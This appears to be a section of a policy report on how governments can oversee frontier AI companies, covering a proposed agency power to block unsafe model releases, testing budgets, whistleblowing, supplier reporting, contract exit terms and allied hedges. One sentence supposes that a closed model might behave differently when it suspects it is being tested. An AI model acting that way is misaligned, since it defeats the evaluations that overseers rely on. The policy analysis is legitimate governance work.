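Anthropic's June framework would let a government agency stop a company from releasing an unsafe model. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most of the small developers that David Sacks worries about.

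Companies would test their own models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and publish a review. The agency could act only if the company had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased, or given too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

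The framework offers several ways to prevent abuse. The agency might have to win in court before acting. In an emergency it could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. It would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and it could not act on its own opinion of the risk.

Eight days earlier, OpenAI proposed a weaker system in which the evaluator cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

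People who oppose a blocking power have several good arguments. The science of testing is young, so evaluators may condemn a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Anthropic itself accepts that the supply of independent evaluators is not yet mature. A ban on one company's model may achieve little if a foreign rival releases a similar one a month later. Officials could also use the power to target critics or help favoured companies, which the events of 2026 make easy to imagine.

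The power to block a release could also damage candour more than any fine would. If an evaluator's finding can stop a product worth billions of dollars, the company has a strong reason to control what the evaluator sees. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in important cases so that companies can't choose the most lenient. That would help with biased evaluators, but engineers would still know that an unguarded remark could keep their model off the market.

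Supporters can reply that the US government already has this power in practice. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observes that Washington has shown it can and will stop a frontier model, but has not settled who should decide or on what evidence. Officials who find a serious danger and have no suitable law are likely to use an unsuitable one, as they arguably did with export controls. This is a strong argument for a statute, but only if the statute also limits the older powers. Otherwise a president who lost in court under the new law could use export controls again.

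The hardest part to get right is how far to limit the agency's judgment. Suppose intelligence officials discover that foreign spies are using a released model to attack power stations, but the independent evaluator has found no significant risk. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's plan, the agency could not act on this intelligence until the evaluator or the company changed its assessment. But if Congress let the agency act on secret evidence, it would restore much of the discretion that companies fear. One compromise would be to let the agency issue a short emergency order based on secret evidence. The order would expire unless a judge with security clearance reviewed the evidence and agreed.

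## Ways to keep informed and supplied without a company's goodwill

Even under a strong disclosure law, a government depends on what a company records and hands over. It can reduce its dependence on the company by finding other ways to learn what frontier models can do, and by preparing its agencies to keep working if they lose access to a model. Most of these measures cost little compared with the models, but they take months or years to build, so a government has to start while relations are still good.

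### The state's own testers

Skilled testers are most useful when a company limits access without ending it. An official who has run hundreds of tests can often tell when a report leaves something out. Testers help much less when a company refuses all access, because they still need a model to test.

The United States spends very little on them. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts it at $15 million by including a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the office needs $26 million to do a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress for $28 million for the office for fiscal 2027. The UK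 AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million over an unspecified period.

Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter came to about $7.9 million an hour, which gives a sense of scale.

| Testing office | Yearly budget | Time in which Anthropic spends as much |
|---|---|---|
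| CAISI in fiscal 2026, with the loan | $15 million | Under 2 hours |
| CAISI as requested for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 3.5 hours |
| CAISI fully equipped, by IFP's estimate | $84 million | 10.6 hours |
| UK AISI, before the new money | £66 million | 10 to 11 hours |

Anthropic spends most of its money on things other than testing, so the table does not show who tests more carefully. But Congress could afford to close the gap, since the fully equipped office would cost about as much as one F-35 fighter.

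Hiring may be harder. IFP puts the full cost of one technical expert at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if none of it went to computing. The office therefore probably has far fewer staff than the "fewer than 200" that The Next Web reported. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wants experts to serve "tours of duty" because they can easily earn more in private firms. Short tours bring in people with recent experience, but some will expect their next job to be at a company whose models they are testing.

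IFP's budget formula allots a small share to computing, about $5.7 million a year, which might not last if a company stopped helping and testers had to pay customer prices. If one attempt at a long hacking exercise cost $500 (a made-up price) and testers wanted 100 attempts at each of 20 exercises, testing each model would cost $1 million, and companies have released six models in three months. Britain's testers have priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, but they cannot run a closed model on them unless the company hands over the model's weights.

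A government can also keep its own testers quiet. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. According to ABC News, it had stopped by November, and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Being closer to the president could bring the testers more money and attention, as supporters of the move argue. But if only the White House sees the results, Congress, the states and allied governments still have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

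### Buying the product and studying open models

American car-safety regulators buy the cars they crash from ordinary dealers, so a manufacturer cannot send them a specially strengthened one. AI testers can likewise open a customer account and test the model a criminal would use, including any changes since launch. This gives a government some of the information it loses when a company refuses to cooperate, for only the price of using the model.

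Anonymous testing of released models comes too late to give officials time to prepare, and it misses unreleased models, versions with reduced safeguards and full reasoning records. It also depends on companies selling their best models to everyone. Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected partners, so an anonymous customer could not have tested it. A company may also close the account of a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents, as a careful company should. It could agree to exempt government accounts, but then it would know who was testing.

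Models with downloadable weights avoid several of these problems. Officials can run one on their own computers, strip out its safeguards and examine its internals without asking anyone. RUSI reports that some open models were approaching the leading systems in tests of hacking skill, although closed models were still better at the hardest kinds of exploitation. The leading closed models can probably do anything a weaker open model can, so tests of open models give officials a minimum estimate of what the closed ones can do.

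That estimate improves if officials test open and closed models side by side while they still can. If they find that open models usually match a closed model's score about six months later, and a company then stops sharing, they can assume its newest model is roughly six months ahead of the best open one. But if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated, a six-month lag now represents as much improvement as a year's lag did before. Officials also cannot use open models to learn whether a particular closed model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and developers may stop releasing open models.

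### Outside evaluators and employees

A company that distrusts officials may still admit independent evaluators, who cannot fine it or restrict its products. METR, for example, saw internal Anthropic data that the public could not. But the company decides whom to admit and what to show them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the companies or by evaluators they select. That leaves out the government testers, but it is a fair criticism of most private evaluation. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and fund them separately, so that they would not lose their income for reporting bad results.

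Evaluators would still need enough access to do their work. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Governments could specify in advance the minimum number of days, model versions and records that evaluators must get.

Some evaluators also have ties to the industry. The data company Scale built a test of chemistry risks, DualChem, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This helps a small office, but Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so officials should be careful about relying on Scale to judge Meta's models.

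Employees can report problems that no outsider would know to ask about, such as the security concerns that OpenAI staff reportedly raised before the Hugging Face breach. A secure channel to the government needs little more than a few people with the technical knowledge to judge the reports. In November 2025, the European Commission opened one for reports about AI companies.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchier. Many American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. California's SB 53 goes further by forbidding developers to punish employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor or an engineer on another team may not qualify. Senators of both parties proposed broader federal protection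 in May 2025.

Money can keep employees quiet even where the law protects them. In 2024 journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity, but employees of all the leading companies still own shares that could fall in value after a damaging report. Informants also struggle to stay anonymous when only a few people know about a problem. A company that fears informants may tell fewer of its staff about problems, which would weaken its internal safety checks.

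### Reports from chip and cloud suppliers

Suppliers can reveal that a company is training a large model even if the company says nothing. Officials can then estimate how much computation the training uses by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves and the training time in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold in California's law. The result is a maximum, because the company may be using some of the chips to serve customers.

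Reports of large-scale computing use would warn officials that a powerful model was coming, which is most useful when a company delays giving them access. Officials could not learn from these reports what the model could do. A 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, required companies to report very large computing clusters. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who were training powerful models, but this would not have covered American developers.

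Suppliers are not neutral either. Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and own shares in it, and Google also trains its own models on chips it designs. Officials can check suppliers' reports against data on electricity use and satellite photographs of data centres, which they can get without anyone's cooperation.

### Replacing a model in 180 days

Better information does not help an agency whose AI model has stopped working. The Pentagon had to plan for losing a model after it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 6 March 2026, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, or by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

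Officials first have to find the software, including copies inside contractors' products. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth had made "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's uses to decide which were dangerous. Someone still had to find them all. The agency then needs a replacement it can use with secret material. Anthropic's clearance had taken 18 months, so six months was realistic only because other companies already had Pentagon contracts. Finally, staff have to connect the new model to their databases, rewrite the instructions they had tuned for Claude, repeat the safety tests and learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes.

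A hypothetical schedule might allow 30 days to find every use of the old model, 45 to agree a contract, 60 to rebuild and test, 30 to run both models together and 15 to remove the old one, which adds up to exactly 180 days. If the contract took 120 days instead of 45, the work would finish 75 days late. Anthropic's own contract talks with the Pentagon had gone on for months.

A replacement may also be worse, which may help explain why the NSA, part of the same department, used Mythos despite the order.

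Contracts can make it easier to switch suppliers. A standard federal clause lets an agency require a contractor to help with a handover for up to 90 days after a contract ends, half the time the Pentagon gave itself. An AI contract could extend this to a year, fix the price and require the company to return the agency's records in a form that a competitor's model could use. These provisions work if a company leaves on bad terms but still obeys the contract, but work badly if it goes bankrupt or a government orders it to stop.

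An installed copy is safer, because the supplier cannot switch it off. But the copy soon becomes outdated, and the appeals court agreed with the Pentagon that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

Agencies can also keep a second supplier in regular use. Suppose this adds $1 million a year in testing and staff time, and losing an agency's only supplier would cost $20 million in disrupted work. If the second supplier would prevent all of that loss, it is worth paying for when the chance of losing the first is above 5 percent a year. The protection is weaker if both companies use the same cloud provider or refuse the same kind of work.

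Publicly owned computers and models would give a state the most independence, but they would cost much more. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of Europe's most powerful public machines for AI, has 5,448 advanced chips and can supply about 48 million chip-hours a year. A developer with 100,000 chips uses that many in 20 days. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports requests for more than 67 million hours in three months, so demand already exceeds supply. A state with this much computing power can run good open models for essential services, but it cannot expect to train a rival to the leading models.

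### What allied countries can do

If a US agency falls out with one American company, it can buy from another. An allied government may lose access to all of them at once, because Washington can restrict every American developer. The White House said it tested models before Britain did "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Britain regained its access in October after its AI minister lobbied for it, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Diplomacy worked and took few resources, but a less friendly official in Washington could reverse the decision again.

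Countries can pool their testers to guard against a company that ignores small governments. Five countries contributing £15 million a year each would have more money than UK AISI had before its latest increase. Companies might welcome this, since some have complained about having to satisfy a different office in every country. But more people would handle each model, so companies could reasonably worry about leaks, although their own security is imperfect too. Butcher recounts that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Pooling also gives little protection against an American order to cut off access, which would affect every member at once.

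Allies need an agreement with Washington itself. The Pentagon already has nonbinding arrangements with more than a dozen allies, including Britain, under which each side tries to give priority to the other's urgent defence orders. Under a similar agreement on AI, Washington could promise 60 days' notice before a restriction and let existing users keep the versions they have, and both sides could commit to sharing test results. Britain's testing gives it something to offer in return, as long as its testers are better funded than the American ones. Officials in Washington would be most tempted to ignore the agreement in an emergency.

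A company's promise to resist its own government offers less protection. RUSI notes that Microsoft has told Europeans it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. The case could take months, and a company would normally have to obey the order in the meantime, as Anthropic did in June.

Some US allies control things the American AI industry needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Norway and Canada have abundant hydroelectric power for data centres, and the EU has about 450 million potential customers. Allies can best use these advantages when negotiating over new investment. A host country could ask for guaranteed service and test results before it approves a data centre, while the company could still build elsewhere but would prefer not to. Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines would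 be much riskier, because ASML depends on American parts and sells to the companies that make chips for American developers. The US government has also threatened tariffs in response to European fines.

Allies can also develop their own models. According to RUSI, a group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Singapore can keep its copy whatever happens, but it depends on a Chinese company for improvements. Some of Britain's efforts at independence also rely on American companies. The Treasury is spending £100 million on a new AI laboratory for biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, which an American export order could make useless.

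### Which hedge covers which loss

The table shows how well each hedge works against five losses. Loss of service means that public agencies can no longer use a product they rely on. The ratings are judgments and assume a government has prepared properly.

| Hedge | Refusal | Delay | Narrower access | Loss of service | Denial by another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public testers | A little | A little | Well | No | A little |
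| Testing as a customer | Partly, after release | No | Partly | No | Only if sales continue |
| Studying open models | Partly | A little | Partly | Partly, if agencies also use them | Partly |
| Independent evaluators | Partly, if the company admits them | Partly | Partly | No | A little |
| Whistleblower channels | Partly | Partly | Well | No | A little |
| Supplier reports | Partly | Well | No | No | No |
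| Several suppliers | No | No | No | Well | Only if one is outside that state |
| Exit terms in contracts | No | No | No | Well, for a limited time | No |
| Public computing and models | A little | No | A little | Partly | Partly |
| Pooled testing | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | A little |
| Agreements between governments | No | A little | A little | A little | Partly |

By combining several hedges, officials can learn that a closed model exists, roughly how capable it is and whether the company's own staff are worried, even if the developer wants to hide it. No hedge gives them early, complete access to such a model. Access denied by another state is the hardest to replace, because most available substitutes are open models that lag behind the frontier.

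### Can a hedge bring on the conflict?

A company may see these preparations as a sign that the government expects to turn on it. A channel for informants or a search for another supplier could make the company more secretive, and officials would then feel they had been right to prepare. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how states that arm only to defend themselves can frighten one another in this way. He argued that the danger is smaller when others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones.

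Hedging also changes what each side gains from cooperation. In the repeated game based on Scholz's theory, a company kept sharing if it gave the next round at least half the weight of the current one. If public testers would discover much of what it withheld, its payoff from withholding might fall from 5 to 4, and it would keep sharing even if it gave the next round only about a third of the weight.

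But a government that can manage without a company also has less to fear from a conflict with it. In Scholz's pollution example, if hedges raised the agency's payoff from conflict from 75 to 90, its threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, and an impatient agency might stop showing restraint. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic partly because other companies were ready to replace it. Judge Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the government's demands and risking a designation.

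Hedges that mainly improve a government's information are less likely to cause conflict than those that mainly make it easier to punish a company. Before any dispute begins, a government can reduce the risk of conflict by putting the same exit terms in every AI contract and paying for testers who study all the leading models. Legal limits on what officials may do to a supplier they no longer need would also help.

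Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, shows that even an expensive and obvious hedge need not ruin a relationship. European governments approved its development in 2002, partly because the US military controlled GPS and could deny it to others. The Pentagon had objected in December 2001 that Galileo's signals might interfere with its own, but in 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible. Galileo cost more than €10 billion and began offering services in 2016. Most new phones now use both systems.
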